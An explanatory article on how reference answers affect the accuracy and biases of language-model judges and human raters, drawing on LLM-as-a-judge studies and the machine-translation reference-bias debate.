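# Reference answers in rating tasks: gains in accuracy and sources of bias

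## What is a reference answer, and how does it enter a rating task?

A reference answer is an answer that a grader is given as correct or good and uses to score other answers. Schoolteachers use one when they mark an exam against a model solution. Reference answers are now also common in work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, where people and models score very large numbers of machine-written answers. A person who scores answers is called a rater, a language model that does so is called a judge, and "grader" covers both. Grading with a reference is called reference-guided, and grading without one is called reference-free.

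*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential test of language models as judges, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts on open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4 did worse at grading mathematics, sometimes accepting a wrong solution to an elementary problem that it could solve when given the problem alone. As one remedy, the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate run, then put that solution into the prompt as a reference beside the answers it had to grade.

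A reference answer supplies knowledge that the grader lacks or fails to apply. It also has a particular wording, method and length, and a grader may reward answers for matching those too. People who design rating tasks want graders to use the knowledge without rewarding these other similarities.

### Kinds of reference

A reference answer can be a final answer, a worked solution or a full response. For example, a school physics question might ask how high a ball rises when thrown straight up at 20 m/s, taking g, the acceleration due to gravity, as 10 m/s². The shortest reference is the final answer, "20 m". A worked solution adds the derivation. It starts from v² = u² − 2gh, where u is the launch speed and v is the speed at height h. Setting v to zero at the top gives h = u²/2g = 400/20 = 20 m. A full response is what a good assistant would send to a pupil. It includes the derivation, a sentence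 on why the ball is momentarily at rest at the top, and perhaps a remark on air resistance.

All of these occur in practice. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used short answers from a collection of trivia questions and had each judge reply only "correct" or "incorrect". *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) used official solutions to British school examinations and textbook questions. Its three human markers received the question and the reference but not the marking scheme, so that they had the same information as the models. In *StudyBench* (2026), the judge of physics and astronomy problems receives both a worked solution and a final answer but is instructed to compare only the final answers.

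The reference may come from an expert, a model stronger than the judge, or the judge itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write references for eleven weaker judges, and tested human-written references with GPT-4o as the judge. In the 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the judge wrote its own references. A reference can be wrong whoever wrote it. An audit of *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, led to corrected reference answers for 245 problems.

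### Three routes to the grader

The simplest method is to show the judge the reference answer alongside the answer being rated. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), the judge reads a question x, a reference answer r and a candidate answer a, then returns a verdict such as true or false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this format especially for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

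Adding a reference can change the question the grader answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes two versions of one rating task, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a reference, the judge rates how truthful the answer is, and with one, it rates how consistent the answer is with the reference. The two questions are equivalent only if the reference is correct and covers everything relevant. If the reference omits a true statement, that statement is still truthful, but it is unclear how consistent it is with the reference.

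A second route is to present the reference as an example of a top-scoring response. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge on 100,000 graded responses, each accompanied by a scoring rubric and a reference that would earn 5 out of 5. They reasoned that the judge would then not need to solve the task, because it could base its score on what the response and the reference have in common. GPT-4 wrote the references. For every instruction, it wrote two distinct top-scoring responses, one to serve as the reference and one for the judge to grade, so the training data included answers that differed from the reference and still deserved full marks. The template is still in use. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) reproduces it, including the phrase "reference answer that gets a score of 5".

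The third route is to derive a rubric from the reference. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that the grader uses to score an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model read a reference and wrote 7 to 20 criteria from it, each labeled by importance. The grader then works from the list and doesn't need to see the reference. For the thrown ball, a sensible list would include "states that the speed is zero at the top" and "obtains 20 m". A careless one would include "uses v² = u² − 2gh", which makes the reference's choice of method a grading criterion.

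### One answer at a time, or two

Graders score in one of two ways. In pointwise scoring, which Zheng and colleagues call single-answer grading, the grader gives one answer a mark. In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise marks can miss small differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge changes.

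Scores for individual responses can be turned into pairwise comparisons. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, gave fifteen human raters reference answers and rubrics for questions about Korean culture and had them score each response from 1 to 5, with a written justification. Two raters scored each response, and their scores were identical or one point apart in about 84% of cases. The researchers then paired responses that scored above 3 with responses that scored 2 or less.

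A reference can be used in either pointwise or pairwise rating. In the pointwise setup used by Gunjal and colleagues, a judge compared each response with the reference and scored it from 1 to 10. Shi and colleagues used references in two versions of pairwise rating. In the first, the judge decided which output followed the instruction better, with the reference as an aid. In the second, the judge picked the output that was more similar to the reference.

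Developers also use these ratings to train language models. A preference label records which of two answers a grader preferred. From many such labels, developers can train a reward model, which outputs a score for any answer, and then adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. With human labels, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference optimisation, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning can also use a computed reward. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), where a program can check the match, an answer earns 1 if its final result matches that of a model-written reference and 0 otherwise. Rubrics work with both reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, because developers can turn scores on the criteria into a single reward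 or into preference labels, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes. If a grader wrongly rewards some feature of an answer, training tends to make that feature more frequent.

### Tasks and errors

A single-answer task, such as giving a date, has one acceptable answer, while a many-answer task, such as writing a summary, has many. A reference date therefore covers everything a grader could accept, but a reference summary is only one of an unknown number of acceptable texts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a reference helped judges on single-answer questions but hurt them on news summaries when they also had the source article. The ball question can be either type because it has one acceptable height but several acceptable derivations. It is a single-answer task if the grader is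 marking the number and a many-answer task if the grader is marking the argument.

A grader can over-credit, by accepting a wrong answer, or under-credit, by rejecting or marking down a correct one. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts and the share of correct answers that it rejects. One of its judges, the small open model Qwen3-8B, was given the reference answers and graded 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell materials, of which 20.4% were correct. It accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the correct ones. Because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by almost four to one, it wrongly accepted far more answers than it wrongly rejected, and its grades implied an accuracy of 32.5%.

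Such imbalances make plain percentages of correct verdicts hard to read. On those same answers, a judge that rejected everything would have given the right verdict 79.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty items flagged + share of sound items left alone)

The judge that rejects everything is right about every faulty item and wrong about every sound one, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. Qwen3-8B's two error rates give a score of (0.830 + 0.927)/2, or about 0.88. Two other measures are recall, the share of real faults that the grader finds, and precision, the share of its complaints that identify a real fault.

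Two biases can produce these errors when raters see a reference. In format bias, a rater gives higher scores to answers that share the reference's wording, layout or style, whatever their quality. In solution fixation, a rater treats the reference's solution as the only good one, which raises the scores of answers close to it and lowers those of valid alternatives.

### Four answers to the ball question

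Suppose that the grader's reference is the worked solution above, and that four answers come in.

| Answer | Content | Result | Main risk with the reference | Main risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uses energy conservation | 20 m | Loses marks for its method | Little, if the grader knows the physics |
| B | Copies the reference's layout, drops the factor 2 | 40 m | Gains marks for its layout | Passes as a tidy derivation |
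| C | Assumes a constant 20 m/s for 1 s | 20 m | Passes because the number matches | Passes if the grader checks only the number |
| D | Correct, three times as long as the reference | 20 m | Loses marks for extra material | Gains marks for length |

Answer A sets the kinetic energy at launch, ½mu², equal to the potential energy at the top, mgh, and reaches the same h = u²/2g. A grader with solution fixation takes marks off because the answer doesn't use v² = u² − 2gh. The instructions for the judges in *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level physics, forbid penalties for valid alternative derivations. Yeadon and colleagues told their judges to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct, but also to mark by comparison with the solution and to be strict about what earns credit. Energy conservation is familiar enough that a judge following these instructions would credit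 it, but a rarer method might lose marks.

Answer B leaves out the 2 in the formula, writing v² = u² − gh, and then follows the reference line by line to 400/10 = 40 m. A grader who has the reference can spot the error by comparing the last lines. But a grader with format bias may still give B generous credit, and some instructions make resemblance the explicit standard. In *AI University* (2025), a study of a teaching assistant for an engineering course, a judge chose between two responses solely by whether they matched the professor's wording, order of ideas and examples. B would beat A by that standard. Without the reference, the error is easy to overlook because each line of B follows from the one before, and only a grader who works out the height or remembers the formula will notice it.

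Answer C multiplies 20 m/s by 1 s to get 20 m. The ball slows steadily from 20 m/s to rest, so its average speed is 10 m/s and the climb takes 2 s. C doubles the speed and halves the time, so the errors cancel. Many grading instructions give such an answer full marks by design. The judge's prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) excludes intermediate reasoning from the verdict, and the one in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving* (2025) awards full marks for the final answer. This is reasonable for counting correct results, but it gives C too much credit if the aim is to assess physics. A grader without a reference can also give C too much credit, since it can solve the problem independently, get 20 m, and stop there.

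Cases like C are not especially rare. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions and labelled the final answer and the reasoning separately. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a genuine error in the reasoning.

Answer D gives the reference's derivation, then explains each step and checks the units. Its score depends on how the grader treats material that is not in the reference. The main prompt of Shi and colleagues discourages content that goes beyond the reference, which would count against D even though every sentence in it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem for factual questions with short references, and recommends that graders treat information missing from the reference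 as an error only if the reference contradicts it or it is false. In reference-free grading, extra material usually helps an answer. Zheng and colleagues found that judges favoured longer answers even when the added text repeated earlier points, a tendency they named verbosity bias. D could therefore beat a concise answer that is just as good.

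## How much does a reference answer improve judgments of correctness?

Without a reference, a judge can find out whether a solution is right by solving the problem itself or by checking the solution line by line. If it can do neither, it has to judge by appearance, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. With a reference, the judge can instead compare the answer with the correct result. How much work this saves depends on the problem. It saves little when checking that x = 2 solves an equation, since that takes only one substitution. It can save much more on a long financial calculation, where checking the answer without a reference may mean redoing most of the work.

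The earliest figures are from Zheng and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with answers by two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. With the default prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. That number fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step before its verdict, and to 3 when it had a reference. GPT-4 had written the references itself, so they contained nothing it could not work out. They helped because it wrote them without seeing the answers it was grading, which could mislead it even on easy problems.

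Twenty judgments is a very small test, and it counted only over-crediting. That matters because many of the references were wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, went through the 40 references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found 15 that were incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

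½ |0·(1 − 3) + (−1)·(3 − 0) + 3·(0 − 1)| = ½ |0 − 3 − 3| = 3.

In its reference answer, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, calculated the area as ½ |0 + 3 − 3| = 0, and concluded that the points lie on one line and form no triangle. A judge that trusts this reference will reject the correct area. It will also reject nearly every wrong area, so it will do well on a test that counts only how often judges accept wrong answers. The fall from 14 failures to 3 is therefore not evidence about how often judges reject correct answers.

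### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues ran a larger test of how a judge's own ability to answer a question affects its grading. They corrected the faulty MT-Bench references by hand and worked with business and finance experts to write 160 new questions with worked answers, which took about an hour per question. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference the judge had written, or with the human-written one. The researchers analyzed each judge's results separately for the questions it had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

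They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance, so κ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives κ for pairwise comparison, where each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
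|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
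| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions it had got wrong, GPT-4o had a κ of 0.30, which means that it picked the correct answer roughly 65% of the time, since chance is about one half with two answers to choose from. The human reference raised that to about 92%. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had got wrong until it had the human reference. The judges' own references helped all five judges on questions they could answer but none of them on questions they could not, as one would expect if a self-written reference only records what the judge already knows.

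When the judges marked one answer at a time, a human reference again helped most on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o's κ rose from 0.46 to 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly and from 0.16 to 0.81 on the others. The higher final κ on the questions it got wrong may not mean that it graded them better, because κ also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which probably differs between the two groups. Comparing references within a group is therefore safer than comparing the groups.

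An average over all questions can hide the problem. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so it could score well overall as a judge while nearly guessing on much of the remaining third. Those questions matter most when a weaker model grades a stronger one. A good reference can make up for a large difference in ability. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed better with the analysts when it had human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

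Human-written references seem to work better mostly because they are correct. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o references that people had checked and found correct, much of the gap to the human-written ones disappeared. This suggests that test builders can have experts check references instead of writing them, although a judge that uses its own references also becomes more lenient towards its own answers. Incorrect references made judges reject many correct answers, and were sometimes worse than no reference or one for an unrelated question. In a few cases, a judge detected the error and overruled the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training.

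The gains may be inflated because the analysts marked with the human-written reference in front of them. A judge given the same reference might agree with them partly because both followed the same text. The result for the checked GPT-4o references makes this less worrying, because the analysts did not have those references when they marked and the judges' marks were still close to theirs. The questions were also designed to have definite answers, so most agreement on them should reflect the facts.

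### The reference and the instructions

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o's references on less clear-cut tasks, with eleven open models as judges. Each judge chose between two answers, and its accuracy was the share of pairs in which it picked the answer people had preferred. The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets. Two are from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, and one of these is adversarial, meaning that the worse answer has a more engaging tone or better formatting. The other three are a set of summaries written to specific instructions, part of a collection in *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and MT-Bench. Human preference covers more than correctness, so the results also reflect whether an answer did what the user asked.

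With a basic prompt and no reference, the judges averaged 72.3%. They averaged 73.3% when they first wrote their own reference and 74.0% when they were given GPT-4o's, so simply including a reference in the prompt added less than two points. The average rose much more, to 79.1%, with RefEval, a prompt that also explains how to use the reference.

Some of the new instructions have nothing to do with references. Shi and colleagues also wrote a reference-free prompt that tells the judge to check whether each answer meets every requirement, contains factual errors or explains more than the user asked for. This prompt makes it possible to partly separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the other instructions.

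| Prompt | No reference | GPT-4o reference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Detailed instructions by Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The reference alone adds 1.7 points and the detailed instructions alone add 1.4. If these gains added up, the judges would reach 75.4%. They reached 79.1%, so 3.7 of the 6.8 points appear only when the judge has both the reference and instructions for using it. Those 3.7 points can't be attributed to either one alone, because an instruction to compare with the reference is useless without a reference. The 95% interval around each average is about 1.5 points either way, so the smaller gains are uncertain, but the jump to 79.1% is well outside that range.

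RefEval extends the reference-free prompt by describing the reference as effective and factually correct and asking the judge to check each answer's facts against it. The judge is also asked to work out why the reference is a good response, and then to compare how closely each answer matches it. The prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference. Shi and colleagues argue that older prompts listed general criteria beside the reference and left the judge to decide how to use it. The wording also seems to matter, since average accuracy dropped to 75.2% when they combined RefEval with a list of evaluation rules.

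With a second prompt, RefMatch, judges simply pick the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style. The same judges averaged 77.7% with it, so for weak judges on these datasets, similarity to a GPT-4o response predicted human preference better than their own judgments of the two answers. GPT-4o, a strong judge, did worse with RefMatch. It scored 86.8% with the reference-free prompt and, using references it had written itself, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch.

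References also raised agreement between any two of the eleven judges, from 76.6% of pairs with the detailed reference-free prompt to 81.4% with RefEval. Higher agreement can mean that more judges are right, or that they make the same mistakes because they all read the same reference. On the adversarial pairs, accuracy rose by 7.1 points and agreement by only 2.0, while on MT-Bench accuracy rose by 5.8 and agreement by 7.1. Agreement between judges who share a reference is therefore poor evidence of their accuracy.

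### Which judges gain

The weakest judges gained most. Mistral-7B chose the human-preferred answer in only 47.0% of pairs with the basic prompt, slightly worse than guessing, and in 69.6% with RefEval. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%. But much of this improvement came from the detailed instructions, since the reference-free prompt alone raised these two judges to 61.2% and 72.3%. Mistral-Nemo gained the most over that prompt, rising from 63.7% to 73.2%.

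The judges that gained least were Llama-3.1-70B, which went from 85.6% to 85.9%, a difference well within the noise, and Qwen-2.5-14B, which fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. The paper's own figures therefore do not support the claim in its appendix that every judge improved significantly over the reference-free prompts. The figures by judge also average 75.8% for the reference-free prompt and 80.0% for RefEval, which would make the gain 4.2 points instead of the 5.4 given by the overall averages.

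Even poor references helped the weaker judge. On four of the datasets, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.0% without a reference, 73.5% with references from GPT-4o, and 73.1% with references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4 points from GPT-4o's references but almost nothing from Tulu's (83.4%, against 83.2% without any). These results are compatible with what Krumdick and colleagues found about wrong references. Their questions each depended on a single result, so a reference that got it wrong was worse than none. Many of the pairs in the later study depend on whether an answer did what the user asked, and even a mediocre reference can show a weak judge what kind of answer the instruction calls for.

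Improved references may help even a judge that is as good as the model that wrote them. Shi and colleagues took 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged while using its own references. One of the researchers then improved those references, seeing the instruction but neither the answers nor the human verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. Two large open models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, gained about as much. The adversarial set has 319 pairs, so 1.6 points is about five of them. Because the researchers selected pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong, any changed verdict could only raise its score, and the experiment could not detect cases in which an edited reference would have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The other three judges' gains are better evidence, because the pairs were not selected by those judges' errors.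 The experiment shows only that better references can correct some errors, and it provides little evidence of how much a strong judge would gain from human references across a whole dataset.

Scoring one answer at a time gave a similar result. The eleven open judges rose from 67.8% with a basic prompt to 73.6% with a version of RefEval, and the average of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. All the judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can answer more of these questions unaided and should gain less from references on them. On questions that even newer models find too hard, the pattern in Krumdick and colleagues' table gives some reason to expect large gains.

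### Which tasks gain

Lyu and colleagues compared task types directly. They collected 438 instructions in eleven categories, each with a response written by a person, and paired answers from various models with answers from one large baseline model. Four people judged each of the 1,752 pairs. Unlike Krumdick and colleagues' analysts, these people never saw the human-written response, so a model judge that used it could not agree with them more often just because both had read it. The table shows how often two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4, agreed with the human majority, without and with the human-written response. The last column shows how often a rule that always picks the shorter answer agreed with that majority.

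| Task | Llama, without → with | GPT-4, without → with | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions (passage supplied) | 64.8 → 73.0 | 54.8 → 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8 → 73.8 | 69.0 → 72.3 | 53.5 |
| Generation (e.g. a poem) | 64.1 → 70.3 | 66.6 → 65.6 | 49.0 |
| Extraction | 69.7 → 75.6 | 67.8 → 69.3 | 57.6 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5 → 66.0 | 60.0 → 64.8 | 42.8 |
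| Classification | 66.0 → 68.1 | 52.1 → 57.5 | 52.9 |
| Rewriting | 73.4 → 75.4 | 68.6 → 70.1 | 45.5 |
| Summarisation | 68.0 → 66.9 | 53.3 → 59.0 | 56.6 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 → 62.5 | 60.0 → 60.1 | 43.8 |
| Open questions | 58.5 → 55.3 | 49.1 → 53.3 | 61.6 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 → 64.0 | 56.3 → 59.8 | 57.8 |
| All tasks | 66.2 → 67.9 | 59.4 → 62.6 | 53.2 |

The overall gains are small, at 1.7 points for Llama and 3.2 for GPT-4. A judge has little room to improve, though, because one person agreed with the majority of the other three in only 67.0% of cases. Each category has about 40 instructions on average, so differences of two or three points mean little.

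With the human response, both judges gained about eight points on closed questions and also improved on numerical reasoning and extraction. These tasks mostly have one acceptable answer. On brainstorming, which has many, the human response didn't help GPT-4 and may have made Llama worse. On summaries, one judge improved and the other got worse. Generation is harder to classify, because Llama gained six points on it and GPT-4 lost one.

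Surprisingly, Llama lost five points on fact checking when it had an expert's response, although such a response ought to help most with facts. The responses did contain useful information, because a much simpler method, which turned each text into a list of numbers and picked the answer closest to the human response, agreed with the raters 71.5% of the time on fact checking, more than either judge in the table. Llama apparently failed to use a good reference. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain level of ability to use a reference at all, because their smallest judge, a Llama 3.1 model, fell from 58.7% to 56.8% overall. Later results suggest that the prompt matters too. Shi and colleagues tried Lyu and colleagues' prompts on their own datasets, where judges of 9 billion parameters or fewer averaged 69.3% without a reference and 71.8% with one. With RefEval, the same judges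 averaged 77.1%.

The table also suggests that RefEval's average gain would probably have been smaller on a broader mix of tasks. Shi and colleagues used only the classification, closed question, extraction, generation and rewriting tasks from the HREF collection. They left out summarisation because another dataset covered it, and brainstorming and open questions partly because people's verdicts on them are more subjective. These reasons are sensible, but Llama-3.1-70B had done better with a reference in all five categories they kept and worse in the three they named as excluded. RefEval's lead over the detailed reference-free prompt is also largest on the HREF tasks, at 82.7% against 75.4%.

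### Could the judges just be preferring shorter answers?

If the people who labelled the pairs preferred short answers, RefEval's instruction against going beyond the reference could raise a judge's accuracy even if the reference didn't help the judge identify correct answers.

The detailed reference-free prompt partly controls for a preference for brevity, because it also asks for brief answers without needless explanation. Any effect of that preference should already be included in its 73.7%, and RefEval's only new instruction about length or detail is the one about going beyond the reference. On MT-Bench, the judges scored 74.6% with the basic prompt, 70.9% with the detailed reference-free prompt and 76.7% with RefEval. If the MT-Bench labels favored brevity, the prompt that asked for it should have beaten the basic one, but it did worse. RefEval did best even though it adds a second instruction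 against extra material, so something other than a preference for short answers must have produced the gain. One possibility is that the reference showed the judge how much detail each question called for.

The objection is stronger for closed questions. Lyu and colleagues' raters favoured short answers there, and always picking the shorter one matched their choice 65.6% of the time, slightly more often than Llama-3.1-70B did without a reference. A one-line reference may have helped Llama just by showing that one line was enough. Across the other tasks, though, the gains don't track the raters' preference for short answers. Llama gained seven points on numerical reasoning and six on generation, where raters chose the shorter answer only about half the time, and it agreed with them less often on open questions and fact checking, where they tended to prefer shorter answers. Lyu and colleagues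 used a different prompt, so their results are evidence about references in general and only indirectly about RefEval.

The instruction against extra material may also have helped on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where the worse answer often has attractive additions that nobody asked for. Removing the instruction from RefEval and running the judges again would measure its effect directly. On the present figures, brevity plausibly accounts for some of the gain on closed questions and adversarial pairs, and for little of it on MT-Bench.

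## What does a reference answer do to human raters?

Researchers in machine translation have tested this question most directly, because a reference lets them use raters who don't know the source language, who are cheaper and easier to find. Someone who knows no Chinese can't check an English translation against the original, but can compare it with a professional's English version. The drawback is that one professional's translation stands in for the original, although most sentences have many good translations.

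### One set of translations, four references

*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested whether scores depend on which professional translation a rater sees as the reference. The study used 100 sentences of Chinese news, each with a machine translation into English and four professional translations. Twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or researchers in related fields, scored the machine translations from 1 to 5 by how much of the reference's meaning each one expressed. They worked in four groups of five, and each group had a different reference. Five more raters, who knew both languages, scored the same translations against the Chinese.

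One of the Chinese sentences means that all of this is out of your control. The machine translated it as "But all this is beyond the control of you." The table gives the four references for that sentence, each group's average score for it, and each group's average over all 100 sentences.

| Reference | Professional translation | Score for this sentence | Average over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 | 1.98 |
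| 2 | However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 | 2.34 |
| 3 | However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 | 2.56 |
| 4 | But you can't choose that. | 2.8 | 2.74 |

Fomicheva and Specia thought raters in this example marked down a correct translation because its wording differed from the reference. That may be part of the explanation, but the references also differ in meaning. "Not everything is up to you" allows that some things are, whereas the Chinese means that none of this is. A rater who gave the machine translation a 2 with that reference may have been following the instructions exactly.

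The averages over all 100 sentences also fit poorly with the idea that raters rewarded similar wording. BLEU, an automatic measure of how many word sequences two texts share, was lowest for reference 4 (0.106, against 0.137 to 0.168 for the others), yet the raters who had reference 4 gave the highest scores. Four references are too few to settle the question. The scores may differ because some references say less than others, which makes it easier for a translation to express all of their meaning.

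The main evidence for bias was that raters agreed more when they had the same reference than when they had different ones. Average Cohen's kappa was 0.197 for pairs with the same reference, 0.163 for pairs with different references, and 0.190 for pairs who worked from the Chinese. The gap between same and different references remained when Fomicheva and Specia used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses (0.373 against 0.330). They reported the difference as statistically significant and concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

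These numbers give little support for the word "strongly". Two raters who shared a reference already disagreed so often that giving them different references reduced their agreement only slightly. The researchers also chose the 100 sentences, out of 919, for which the machine translation's similarity to the four references varied most, so the reduction would probably be smaller on ordinary text.

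### The reply

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, went back to the data and the released code and argued that the finding rested on statistical mistakes. To see whether 0.197 and 0.163 differed by more than chance, Fomicheva and Specia had repeatedly drawn random samples of rater pairs and recalculated the average kappa, a procedure that resembles the bootstrap. Ma and colleagues listed four departures from the standard method:

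- The code drew only 50 samples, where 1,000 is typical.
- Each sample had 20 pairs, when it should have had as many as the full data.
- No pair could appear twice in a sample, which the bootstrap requires.
- The reported intervals covered much less of the results than the stated 99%.

Correcting the last mistake alone made the intervals for same and different references overlap, even at the looser 95% level, and they still overlapped with all four mistakes corrected. When Ma and colleagues compared individual pairs, kappa differed significantly in only 13% of comparisons between a same-reference pair and a different-reference pair, and in 12% of comparisons between two pairs of the same kind.

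These corrections remove the evidence for a strong effect, but they don't show that the effect is zero. Two 95% intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the averages is significant. Comparing pairs one by one can also easily miss a shift of 0.03, because each kappa is a noisy estimate from only 100 sentences.

Ma and colleagues made a similar objection to the average scores. The four groups' averages spanned 0.76 points, but the most and least generous raters in one group were 0.97 apart despite sharing a reference, so the differences between groups might come from the raters. This comparison overstates how much chance could explain, because an average over five people varies less than one person's score. The gaps between the most and least generous rater in the four groups were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.33 between individuals.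 Averages of five would then have a standard deviation of 0.33/√5, or about 0.15, and four such averages would typically span about 0.3 by chance, less than half the actual span. If the volunteers joined the groups at random, the choice of reference probably moved the scores, although this is a rough calculation on twenty people.

The new experiments by Ma and colleagues give better evidence about how wording affects scores. Professional translators corrected each machine translation, using only the original text and the machine's output. These corrections should change only the machine's errors, so raters who compare a translation with its correction have little reason to penalise harmless differences in wording. Crowd workers scored each translation from 0 to 100, once against its own correction and once against an ordinary reference. Each average included at least 15 judgments. A good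 translation that lost marks for unfamiliar wording would score high against the correction and low against the reference, while a bad one that gained from superficial similarity to the reference would score higher against the reference than against the correction.

Scores against the correction and scores against the reference mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.885 on 100 Chinese–English translations and 0.854 on 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU, which rewards shared wording, correlated with the correction-based scores at only 0.399 and 0.588. One translation in each set stood out with a high score against the correction and a low one against the reference. In the Chinese–English case, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish case, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple or unaffected man), while the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a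 sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both translations correct, so the raters had marked down a valid alternative.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If ordinary references led raters to lower every score by the same amount, the correlation would not change. The experiments therefore can't show whether references lower scores in general, though a uniform shift would not affect how systems are ranked. Two of the researchers, Graham and Baldwin, had also helped design the rating method under test, so an independent replication would be useful.

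Together, the two papers support a narrower claim than "strong bias". When raters have clear instructions to compare meaning, and many of them score each translation, translations seem to get little undeserved credit for wording similar to the reference's. The reference's meaning still affects the score, so a good translation scores lower when the reference is wrong or is based on a different reading of an ambiguous phrase.

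### Why translation raters went back to the source

Ma and colleagues found no significant bias, but translation researchers still turned to rating against the original text. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) give reference bias as one reason for this change and report earlier findings that source-based rating is more reliable overall, provided the raters know both languages. Faulty references were another problem. In 2018, the organisers of the main annual translation competition noted several complaints about badly formed references, and one research team had the competition's texts translated again because it doubted the quality of the existing human translations.

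Better machine translation probably made the change unavoidable. By 2018, researchers were asking whether machines had caught up with human translators. Raters can't answer that if they treat the human translation as the standard, because a machine translation can then at best equal it, and any improvement counts as a deviation. They have to rate the human translation alongside the machine translations. The problem has since grown, and *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations available.

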